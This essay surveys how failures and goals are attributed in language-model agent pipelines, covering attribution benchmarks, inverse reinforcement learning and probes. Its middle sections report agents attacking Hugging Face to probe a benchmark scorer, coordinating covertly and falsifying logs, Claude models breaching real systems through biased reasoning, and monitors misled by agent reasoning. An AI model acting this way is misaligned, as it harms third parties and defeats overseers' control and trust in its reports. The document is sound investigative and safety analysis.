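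In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) present Who&When, a dataset of 184 failures from 127 systems in which several language-model agents work on a task together. An algorithm assembled 126 of these systems, and engineers built the other, Magentic-One, by hand. The tasks came from GAIA and a similar benchmark.

Three experts labeled each failure with the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. They divided the logs among themselves, then discussed every uncertain label until all three agreed, and finally checked each other's work. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The work took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure.

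Zhang and colleagues then had language models look for the same agents and steps in three ways. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly picked which half of the log contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step, and some methods did worse than random guessing. On the logs from Magentic-One, the best step accuracy was only 8.77%.

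These figures measure agreement with the experts, who were themselves judging from a log what a correction would have changed.

### Decisive errors

Zhang and colleagues call the mistake they are looking for a decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of agent i at step t, replace it with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the later steps adjust. Call the new run τ'. The original action was a decisive error if

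Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ') = 0

Two components can meet this definition in the same run. Suppose a researcher agent reports a wrong date and a checker agent approves it. A correct date would have saved the run, and so would a proper check. Zhang and colleagues blame the earliest decisive error, which is the researcher's. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame the checker, because the run could still have recovered until the checker approved the date. An engineer can't choose between these rules from the log, but the choice determines which component they will repair.

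Sometimes no single correction would prevent the failure, as when two workers each introduce a bug and the tests fail unless both bugs are fixed. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) blames the step whose correction would reduce the failure most.

Zhang and colleagues also adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this makes a harmless typo in the first step decisive, because the run succeeds once every later step is correct. If the system instead continues on its own from the corrected step, it may succeed in six attempts out of ten. The error is then decisive only with some probability, and we would need to compare this success rate with the rate when the system continues from the original step.

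A more serious gap for our question is that the definition attributes every mistake to an agent that acted, and so never to code that shortens the history between two actions. In the log from Yue's inbox, the decisive error would be the agent's first deletion, even if compaction had removed the instruction to wait. Chen and colleagues come closer to filling this gap by counting functional modules, such as planning and orchestration, as components. But an error could still be attributed to a compaction routine only if the routine had its own step in the record.

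### Fuller records and better models

Chen and colleagues argue that many failures can't be attributed without knowing what each component received. A worker that ignores a condition and a worker that never received it can produce the same output. They estimate that developers can't reliably attribute at least 21% of the Who&When failures from outputs alone.

They therefore built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures in 380 runs of three systems. Its records include each component's inputs and outputs, and a description of the system with its prompts, tools and code. Experts labeled these failures too. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their first independent labels scored 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step.

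The table shows how well an agent that could search the records performed with different amounts of information. In the last row, the agent could also rerun the system from a suspected step.

| Information available | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and system description | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Outputs, inputs and system description | 66% | 30% |
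| All of these, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

Better observability clearly helped, since the first four rows use the same failures and the same method. The inputs and the system description helped more together than separately, perhaps because it is hard to notice that an input lacks an instruction without knowing that it should be there. Reruns contributed less, and their gain of three points comes from six more failures out of 220, which could be chance.

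The evidence that better models help is weaker. Claude Sonnet 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did better than two smaller models on these records, but GPT-4o was in the stronger group despite being more than a year older than Sonnet 4.5. Zhang and colleagues also tried the reasoning models o1, from OpenAI, and DeepSeek-R1, and neither reached an accuracy they considered usable. None of these is a current frontier model, so newer ones may do better.

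Better methods have also brought some progress. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues reported improving step accuracy on Who&When by up to 8.27% over the best earlier methods, in tests with six models. Their method lists every small deviation in the log and graphs which steps depend on which. It then follows the graph forward and backward from a suspected error and estimates how corrections would change the result. A language model generates these corrections and predicts their effects, so nobody observes what the system would have done. The method also uses the correct answer to the task, which developers often don't have when a deployed pipeline fails. In Chen and colleagues' tests, withholding the correct answer lowered accuracy from 66% to 59% for identifying the component at fault and from 30% to 26% for identifying the step.

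### Motives in the Hugging Face incident

Finding the step that caused a failure still doesn't explain why the agent took it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on a cybersecurity benchmark called ExploitGym when about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents exchanged.

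According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents seem to have acted mainly to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. METR had AI agents label the reasons written by 100 participants that joined in the busiest hour, allowing several reasons each. Of these participants, 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 wanted to help other agents. When the labeling agents had to pick one main motive per participant, they picked the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it had no time to check the labels in detail.

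The agents also falsely believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check that they had solved the task in the permitted way. METR understands that OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting answers they had already worked out. An observer who assumed that the agents understood the scoring would conclude that the attack could not raise their scores, and might infer that they valued it for its own sake.

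Faults in the setup also contributed. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs have no solution of the permitted kind, and METR concludes that impossible tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI also meant to isolate the agents from each other, but they found a way to communicate. These faults help explain why the agents looked for another way to succeed, but not why they were willing to carry out the attack. In the 10 to 30 transcripts that METR checked for this, agents often wrote that such actions were outside their task, and none concluded that the attack was an intended part of it. It is therefore unlikely that the agents attacked because they wrongly believed they were allowed to.

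A reward for each agent's own score doesn't fit all of their behavior either. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of success in experiments that could only benefit others. They may have had a goal of helping other agents, or they may have treated messages from other agents as instructions. Some also thought they had already spoiled their own chances, so the sacrifice would have seemed small. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, but the investigation did not cover training.

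### Anthropic's two accounts

After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own cybersecurity tests and found that three Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations' systems. In each test, the prompt said the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) reports no evidence that any model was pursuing a goal of its own. It attributes most of the behavior to a false belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, and describes the incidents as closer to a failure of the harness and operations than of the models' alignment.

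In September, Anthropic revised this account. It regretted basing such strong claims about Claude's beliefs on what Claude had said it believed. It now blames biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and recklessness, a tendency to continue a task even when this could cause harm. It still found no goals beyond the assigned task.

The most detailed evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result on its own, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the original model's reasoning clearly treated only 1% of them that way. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the bias, because the copies had to answer a question that the original often didn't address. But the original described 72% of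 the results as part of the simulation.

Anthropic also edited the transcript and let the model continue from there. When signs that the internet was real were added at one point, the share of continuations in which the model said it was or might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When an added line stated outright that the target was on the public internet, the model never took the planned harmful action by the original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

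These results count against the explanation that the model acted only because it sincerely thought nothing was real. But we can't determine from them how much of the behavior came from biased reasoning and how much from recklessness. Suppose the model proceeds whenever the expected harm is less than the task's value of 1. A model with a biased planner might assign a harm of 20 but put the probability that the target is real at only 4%, which gives an expected harm of 0.8. A model whose reward gives little weight to harm might correctly put the probability at 90% but assign a harm of only 1.05, which gives 0.945. Both models proceed, and both stop once they are certain the target is real.

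The scaffold also affected the model's stated beliefs. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging this possibility rose from near zero to about 40%.

Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have made a different mistake. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that attacking the company was part of the exercise. It proceeded much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, so a false belief about permission probably explains part of its behavior.

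### Runs missing from the record

The third model, an internal research model, stopped its attack after recognizing a real company, which Anthropic cited in July as a reason for cautious optimism. Anthropic later restarted the model repeatedly from the same point, and it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of attempts, so the original log accurately recorded an unusual outcome.

The log also couldn't show how the model would behave if it were allowed to give up. When Anthropic added an instruction permitting it to end a broken task without penalty, the model always did so within four turns of discovering that its original target had gone down. Someone reading only the log could have thought the model was determined to continue, when it had not been told it could stop.

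Restarted runs are limited because they begin from a history that may already contain harmful actions, which can encourage more. In the longer continuations, another Claude model also simulated the tool results. METR could not restart runs of the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated it.

Another problem is how the logs were selected. Who&When and TraceElephant contain only failures. If a check is missing from 90% of failed runs, its absence looks like the cause, but the check may be missing from 90% of successful runs too. Similarly, METR's transcripts came from agents that had used the shared message board, out of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. Of 100 participants, 97 wanted information about the scorer, but we can't tell whether this made them join, because agents that stayed away may have wanted it just as much.

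Investigators can also miss cases or receive falsified records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million found no others of similar severity. In the Hugging Face case, agents had falsified some of the recorded tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts, though the only falsifications METR found were small, obvious tests.

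Investigators rely on language models to read the records because there are so many, and these models can accept the explanations they are supposed to check. METR's analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent they were reviewing. Anthropic found that one of its new monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated.

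The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of such incidents to examine whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behavior. METR's own investigation covered neither question. Anthropic did search its training data for the origin of the biased reasoning and found examples of it, but no single root cause.

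## Evidence from inside: code, component tests and model internals

Developers can read a pipeline's scaffold, log everything that passes between its parts and replace any part, which nobody can do with a person. This access removes much of the ambiguity that comes from the code. The remaining ambiguity is in the language model, whose weights developers may be able to copy but can't read the way they read a program.

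### Three levels of access

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access to an agent. With black-box access, we can run the agent in any environment and so learn its policy. With white-box access, we can also see the algorithm that produces the policy. With structured white-box access, we also know what the parts of the algorithm mean, for instance that one module contains the agent's beliefs and another its preferences.

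Developers have white-box access to their own scaffold. If they use an open-weight model, they also have white-box access to the model, whose weights are billions of unlabeled numbers. If they call a model on another company's servers, they have only black-box access to it.

Well-named code does not by itself give structured access. A programmer chose the names, and a pipeline would run exactly as before if someone renamed its variable "goal" to "tuna". Armstrong labels a module "Tuna" in one of his diagrams to make this point.

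Many algorithms produce the same policy, and many sets of labels fit the same algorithm. Armstrong thinks simplicity is a good criterion for choosing between algorithms but a bad one for choosing between labels. He draws an agent in which observations update the beliefs and the preferences, and both feed an action selector. If we swap the labels "beliefs" and "preferences", the diagram keeps its shape. We can also shrink both modules until they only pass information along, and count everything else as the action selector. This description is simpler because we no longer have to specify where the modules begin and end. It is also almost exactly the indifferent planner.

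He therefore adds requirements on what counts as a preference, such as that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. In a pipeline, this would separate the system prompt, which stays fixed, from the message history, which changes at every step. But Yue's instruction to wait was presumably in the history, since compaction removed it, so under this requirement it would count as one of the agent's beliefs.

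### Do modules reveal preferences?

A reader of Armstrong's post objected that a preference for short descriptions might favor sensible modules. Reusing functions makes a program shorter than copying code does, and marking the boundaries between modules adds little text. Armstrong replied that the division that shortens a program most is unlikely to separate preferences from everything else.

Another example in the objection was a hockey game in which the teams switch sides for the second period. If we describe a team as a set of skills plus a net to aim at, we have to change only the net, whereas otherwise we have to describe the team's movements all over again. Armstrong answered that humans find such divisions easy because we have a theory of mind, and that an observer without one might not find them simple. He conceded that such an observer might still find them simple, and thought the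 question worth investigating empirically.

The hockey argument seems right for anything the prompt controls. If a user replaces "summarize these files" with "translate these files" and the pipeline's behavior changes to match, a description of the pipeline with a separate task module is much shorter than one without. This is fair evidence that the task text works as a goal. But the argument does not help with a goal that the model learned in training, because nobody knows which numbers in the model to change to switch that goal. It also does not distinguish goals from limits, because a list of blocked commands is another short text that changes the pipeline's behavior when a developer edits it.

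There may also be no part of the program that corresponds to preferences. Another reader suggested that observers may calculate preferences from many parts at once, with a formula that appears nowhere in the program. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent. The retriever example fits the reader's suggestion. The observer inferred that A was worth 1.33 less than B, but no variable in the pipeline has that value. It resulted from the retriever and the selector together.

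### The retriever with its shortlists logged

The retriever dropped the best option, A, in 80% of cases before the selector could see it. If the developers log the shortlists, the observer can compare A and B using only the runs in which both reached the selector. These are the 10% of runs in which the retriever dropped C. The selector picks A in 73.1% of them and B in 26.9%, and

log(0.731/0.269) ≈ 1.00

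which is the true difference in value.

This correction leaves less data to work with. Only about 100 of the 1,000 choices are between A and B, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.56 to 1.44. The much narrower interval calculated without the shortlists was wrong.

The other shortlists let us test whether a softmax with one value per option describes the selector, which the three overall shares could not do. The log odds are 2.00 in choices between A and C, and 1.00 in choices between B and C. Such a softmax requires the A-to-C log odds to equal the sum of the A-to-B and B-to-C log odds, and they do. If the A-to-C log odds had been 1.5, we could have rejected the softmax.

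The correction also assumes that the retriever's chance of passing an option doesn't depend on how good the option is on that occasion. If A suits some tasks better than others, and the retriever passes it mostly on those tasks, the logged choices will make A look better than it usually is. The observer would then need to record the tasks and compare choices made on similar ones.

### The same problem inside the model call

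We now know that the selector picks A over B with odds of 2.7 to 1, B over C with the same odds, and A over C with odds of 7.4 to 1. But the selector is itself a call to a language model, and we don't know its planner. At least four decompositions fit these odds exactly:

| Planner of the selector | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisily rational, β = 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
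| Noisily rational, β = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Prefers worse options, β = −1 | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| Produces these odds for any reward | 0 | 0 | 0 |

We have the same problem as before in a smaller component, since all four predict the same choices and more logs of the selector's inputs and outputs won't distinguish between them.

Isolating a smaller component still helps, because knowing what the selector read can rule out some explanations. One is that the selector has no preference and picks the first option in its prompt 73.1% of the time, with the options always in alphabetical order. This fits the choices between A and B and between B and C, but it predicts that A beats C only 73.1% of the time, when the true figure is 88.1%.

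We could ask the model why it chose A or read its written reasoning. Anthropic relied on such statements in its first account of its cybersecurity incidents and later regretted doing so.

### Constraint or preference

Even a line of code that everyone understands can be described as either a constraint or part of the reward. Suppose the scaffold stops every run after 20 steps. We can call this a constraint on a planner that would otherwise have continued, or we can say that the planner is unconstrained and the agent's reward subtracts a million points for each step after the twentieth. If the agent plans with the limit in mind, its behavior is the same under both descriptions. If a developer then raises the limit to 40, we can say that she loosened a constraint or changed the agent's preferences, and both descriptions fit the new behavior.

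The claim that the agent prefers to take fewer steps is testable only if it is more specific, such as a penalty of half a point per step. If each step has a 10% chance of earning 10 points, it is worth 1 point on average and the agent should continue. If the chance is 3%, it is worth only 0.3 points and the agent should stop immediately. An agent with only a 20-step limit would continue in both cases. The experiment can therefore rule out a flat penalty per step, but not the million-point penalty, which was designed to match the limit.

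Armstrong describes two agents whose code would settle a similar question, if we accept his rule for reading it. In *Anchoring vs Taste*, both agents judge chocolate and respond to whether it contains nuts and to whether they saw a movie in which someone bought chocolate for £0.01 or for £100. In the agent modeled on a human, one module passes information about the nuts to another, while the movie changes the judgment without being part of that message. Armstrong calls the response to nuts a preference and the response to the movie a bias. The roles of the nuts and the movie are swapped in the other agent, so he reverses the labels, even though the two agents behave identically.

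Under this rule, a scaffold that tells every worker how many steps remain gives the agent a preference about how many steps to use, while one that cuts runs off without warning gives it a bias. That is a reasonable way to talk, but the rule is a normative assumption that doesn't come from the code. Armstrong also warns in *What are biases anyway* that the word "bias" covers many kinds of thing, and that a given formalism may be unable to express some of them. The softmax, for instance, cannot express an option that the model never saw.

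### Restoring a dropped input

Developers can still eliminate many explanations by changing one thing at a time. Suppose an email agent deletes mail without permission, and the logs of its inputs show that compaction had removed the instruction to wait. The model may follow whatever instructions it can read, it may want to delete the mail regardless of instructions, or it may overlook instructions in long inputs. These explanations predict different results when the developers put the instruction back:

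| Change | Model follows what it reads | Model wants to delete the mail | Model overlooks instructions in long inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the instruction | Waits | Deletes | Deletes |
| Restore it and shorten the other text | Waits | Deletes | Waits |

If the agent stops deleting once the instruction is restored, the model had not been ignoring it. If the agent still deletes, we need the shorter input to distinguish a goal from a limitation. Neither change can show why a model follows what it reads. It may care about the user's wishes, or it may have learned to imitate obedient text.

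### Swapping one component

In the retriever example, we can replace the retriever with code that passes all three options, or the selector with code that picks at random from the shortlist. The table shows how often each combination chooses A.

| Selector | Faulty retriever | All three options passed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 10% | 33% |
| Original model | 16% | 67% |

The model chooses A 67% of the time when it can see every option. This refutes the theory that the selector ranks B highest and would choose it from a full list, but it doesn't establish which of the selector's own decompositions is right.

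How much the retriever contributes to A's low share also depends on the selector. Repairing the retriever adds 23 percentage points with a random selector and 50 with the original model as selector. Gringras's sycophancy results include a more extreme case, in which map-reduce helped one model and hurt another.

If bad behavior persists after developers swap the model, they will usually suspect the scaffold. The evidence against the scaffold is weaker when the two models learned from similar data, because they may share the same fault.

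### Removing an option that was not chosen

If removing an unchosen option changes the pipeline's choice, we can infer that the selector preferred its original choice to the removed option, as long as the filter is an attention filter. With logged shortlists, we can check this condition instead of assuming it. For the scaffold whose context overflowed, the log would contain only C before we removed A, and both B and C afterwards, so we would know not to make this inference.

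Without the logs, this test can leave an important question open. *Choosing for the Right Reasons* (2023) describes someone choosing a room to watch a movie in. He picks movie A over movie B when both rooms are empty. If a disabled stranger is watching A, he picks B in an empty room, even when another empty room is also showing A. But when his only options are to watch A alone or with the stranger, he joins the stranger. He seems to avoid the stranger only when he can pretend that his choice was about the movie.

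From the removal rule, we can infer only that he prefers watching B alone to watching A with the stranger. According to the paper, the model of Masatlioglu and colleagues also allows the opposite of prejudice, a preference for the stranger's company when the movie is the same.

A coding pipeline could treat human review in this way, skipping review whenever it can submit a different patch instead but accepting it when the only alternative is the same patch without review. If the scaffold had hidden some of these options from the model, the shortlists would help us choose between the two readings. If the model saw every option each time, the cause of the pattern is inside the model call, and we can't use the shortlists to decide which reading is right.

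### Varying the environment and probing the model

A model with the wrong goal could behave well in all of these tests because good behavior happens to serve that goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason to examine a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, as well as testing its behavior. They studied GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it moved one step at a time toward a goal square in grids drawn as text.

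They first rotated, reflected or transposed the grids, or swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes made a significant difference to the agent's performance, which counts against explanations such as a habit of moving right that often happens to lead to the goal.

The agent's behavior was harder to interpret when Arghal and colleagues added a key with no door to unlock. It picked up the key in 17% of runs. Only about 3% of its moves were suboptimal, but three quarters of those went toward the key. The researchers suspect that the goal in the prompt conflicts with an association between keys and progress that the model learned from texts about games. That would explain where the behavior comes from, but the agent could still either value keys or wrongly expect them to be useful.

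They then trained probes, small classifiers that predict some fact from a model's activations. Some probes predicted whether each square of the grid held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. The best of these were right about 70% of the time and placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average. Other probes predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 25% for guessing. So the activations contain at least a rough map and some information about the agent's next move.

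We can use a decoded map to check whether a suboptimal move would have been optimal if the map were accurate. On average, 57.9% of the suboptimal moves would have been. If the map represents what the model believed, more than half of these errors may need no explanation in terms of goals.

This figure probably overstates what false beliefs explain. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a randomly wrong map would justify many wrong moves. The share was highest in grids with few walls (88.4%) and lowest in mazes (37.4%). The true grid also explained the agent's moves better than the decoded map in nearly every condition. When the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the goal, the decoded maps did better than the true grid, but a longer list of candidates will fit more moves regardless of what the model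 believes.

We also don't know whether the model uses the information that the probes found. Arghal and colleagues tried to change the agent's moves by replacing activations, but succeeded only when they replaced them in every layer at once. Replacing them in a single layer, at the positions where the probes worked, had no effect.

A more basic limitation for inferring an unknown reward is that the researchers chose the goal themselves. They could train their probe to find the goal square because they had thousands of examples with that square labeled. Nobody has such labels for a goal that a model may have picked up in training without anyone's knowledge. We can therefore use such probes to check whether a model keeps track of a goal we gave it, but not to list its goals.

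### The gap between beliefs and actions

In October, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) went further in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* and tried to measure beliefs, preferences and decisions separately. They analyzed 3,194 decisions by the same model in a single 9 × 9 grid with a key and a locked door. They used probes to estimate the agent's beliefs about its position, the key and the door.

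They split the value that an action is expected to lose into two parts:

expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information

Suppose the agent thinks there is a 60% chance that it is in a place where going left is worth 1 and going right is worth 0, and a 40% chance that it is in a place where the reverse is true. If it knew where it was, it could always earn 1. Given its actual beliefs, its best choice is to go left, which it expects to earn 0.6, so perfect information is worth 0.4. If it goes right, it expects 0.4, so the belief–action gap is 0.2 and the total regret is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6.

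After the model had reasoned, the average gap fell from 0.467 to 0.268. The decoded beliefs became less accurate, with the probe's accuracy on the exact position falling from 34.8% to 13.1%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning made the agent's actions more consistent with its beliefs but did not make its beliefs about the grid more accurate.

To calculate the gap, though, they needed to know how much the agent valued each state. They inferred these values from its actions, using IRL and assuming noisy rationality with β = 1, so the separation problem recurs inside a single model. If the model's choices don't follow a softmax, the inferred values will partly reflect its planner, and the gap will be wrong.

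The inferred values also predicted new actions poorly. Their accuracy was 29.2% before reasoning and 45.2% after, compared with 25% for guessing among four moves. The large gap before reasoning may therefore mean that the agent acted against its preferences, or only that the researchers had inferred those preferences badly. The researchers also fitted the values separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge that IRL does not recover the model's true values and that their measurements can't identify the cause of each failure.

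Their experiments with text depend less on these assumptions. When they gave the model reasoning copied from a different decision, it assigned a probability of 60% to 67% to the action that accompanied that reasoning and 13% to 17% to its original action. Adding one sentence in favor of the model's second choice always changed the decision when the model had given its chosen action a probability below 70%, and changed it in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 95%. Adding a neutral sentence changed the decision in 9.6% of cases.

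Editing the activations was much less effective. Pushing them in a direction associated with a particular action produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction. Even replacing the entire internal state for the last 12 words or word fragments of reasoning worked in only 20.8% of cases.

These results come from one small model in one grid, but they matter for pipelines because the scaffold decides which text the model reads. If a sentence can redirect an action this easily, code that shortens, copies or deletes the model's earlier reasoning can redirect it as well. Developers can run this kind of test without access to the weights.

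### Starting from a known goal

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) reverse the direction of IRL by recovering an agent's model of the environment from its policy and known goals. They assume only that the agent's chance of achieving each goal of up to n steps is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, not that the agent is rational.

Their method gives the agent a goal that it can reach in either of two incompatible ways and records which way it tries. A competent agent tends to try the way that is more likely to work, so its choices contain information about the probabilities in its environment. If P is the true probability of a transition, the estimate is off by at most

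√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If the probability is one half and the failure rate δ is 10%, the error is at most about 0.11 for goals of 51 steps and 0.05 for goals of 201 steps.

Developers could use this idea to test whether a pipeline's mistakes come from false expectations about its tools. But they would have to assume that the pipeline pursues the goals they give it, which is what someone who suspects a hidden goal doubts. The method also fails for agents that care only about the next step. Richens and colleagues prove that nothing about the environment can be recovered from such an agent's policy, even if it is optimal. A worker call that sees one subtask and returns one answer may well be such an agent.

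### Bounds on behavior in a new environment

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt consider every internal model that fits the agent's behavior and ask whether they all rule out the same action in a new environment. They assume that the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility according to its own world model. They also assume grounding, which means that this model correctly predicts what each action does in the environment where we observed the agent. The observer must also know how much utility each action gave the agent there.

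Suppose an email agent can either ask before deleting anything or delete immediately, and its utility is 1 if the user is satisfied and 0 if not. We have observed it with long and short inboxes and want to predict what it will do when every inbox is long. In the long inboxes we observed, asking satisfied the user 90% of the time, while deleting immediately did so 20% of the time.

If 80% of the observed inboxes were long, we know how each action turned out in those. For the other 20%, we don't know what the agent believes would have happened if the inbox had been long. In the worst case for asking, it believes that asking would always have failed there and deleting would always have worked. Asking is then worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the agent, and deleting is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.36. Asking is better by at least 0.36 under every model that fits, so we can predict the agent won't delete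 immediately.

For a utility of 0 or 1 and no further context, the smallest possible advantage of action d over action d\* in condition z is

P_d(z, Y = 1) + P_d\*(z, Y = 0) − 1

where Y is the utility and P_d gives the probabilities when the agent takes action d. If this number is positive, the agent will not take d\*. The bound is exact, so if the number is negative, some model that fits all the data makes d\* the better action.

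If only 10% of the observed inboxes were long, the same calculation gives 0.09 + 0.08 − 1 = −0.83, and we can't rule out either action. In this example, we can exclude immediate deletion only if at least 59% of the inboxes are long. More generally, the bound can be positive only if the probabilities of z under the two actions add up to more than 1. If the agent's action doesn't affect z, then z has to hold in more than half of the observed cases. Someone who had watched Yue's agent only on its small test inbox would get an uninformative bound of −1.

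Bellot and colleagues give a medical example in which the bounds are too wide even though the condition is fairly common. An AI system chooses between two treatments for patients, 40% of whom have high blood pressure, and we want to know which it would choose if every patient had it. The advantage of one treatment over the other could be anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8, so the system might choose either.

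Observing the agent in more environments tightens the bounds. If the developers simulate only long inboxes, the condition always holds and the bound equals the true difference, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. If the agent learns that something about its environment has changed but the observer doesn't know how, the bound is −1 whatever the data. Some of the agent's beliefs can't be determined from its behavior even in the original environment. For example, no behavior can prove that an agent thinks a person would have fared differently as a member of another group.

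The bounds widen when we relax the assumptions. In the medical example, allowing the system's beliefs to differ from reality by up to 0.1 lowers the worst case from −0.4 to −0.55. Bellot and colleagues also allow for an agent that notices only differences in utility above some threshold λ. To rule out an action, the bound then has to exceed λ instead of 0. The bound in the email example was 0.36, so with a threshold of 0.4 we could no longer rule out immediate deletion.

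The assumption about utility matters most for us because the method takes as given what IRL is supposed to find. Bellot and colleagues consider a system that has learned a proxy for its intended goal. In the medical example, the worst case is −0.64 if the proxy is satisfied at least 90% of the time when the intended goal is, and −1 if we know nothing about how the two are related.

The threshold λ also does not cover dropped options, because an agent that overlooks small differences still compares the actions it is given. If a scaffold leaves asking out of the options it gives the model, the pipeline may delete the mail immediately even though asking is better under every world model that fits. A developer who wants to rely on these bounds therefore has to check the logs to confirm that the model was given the better action.
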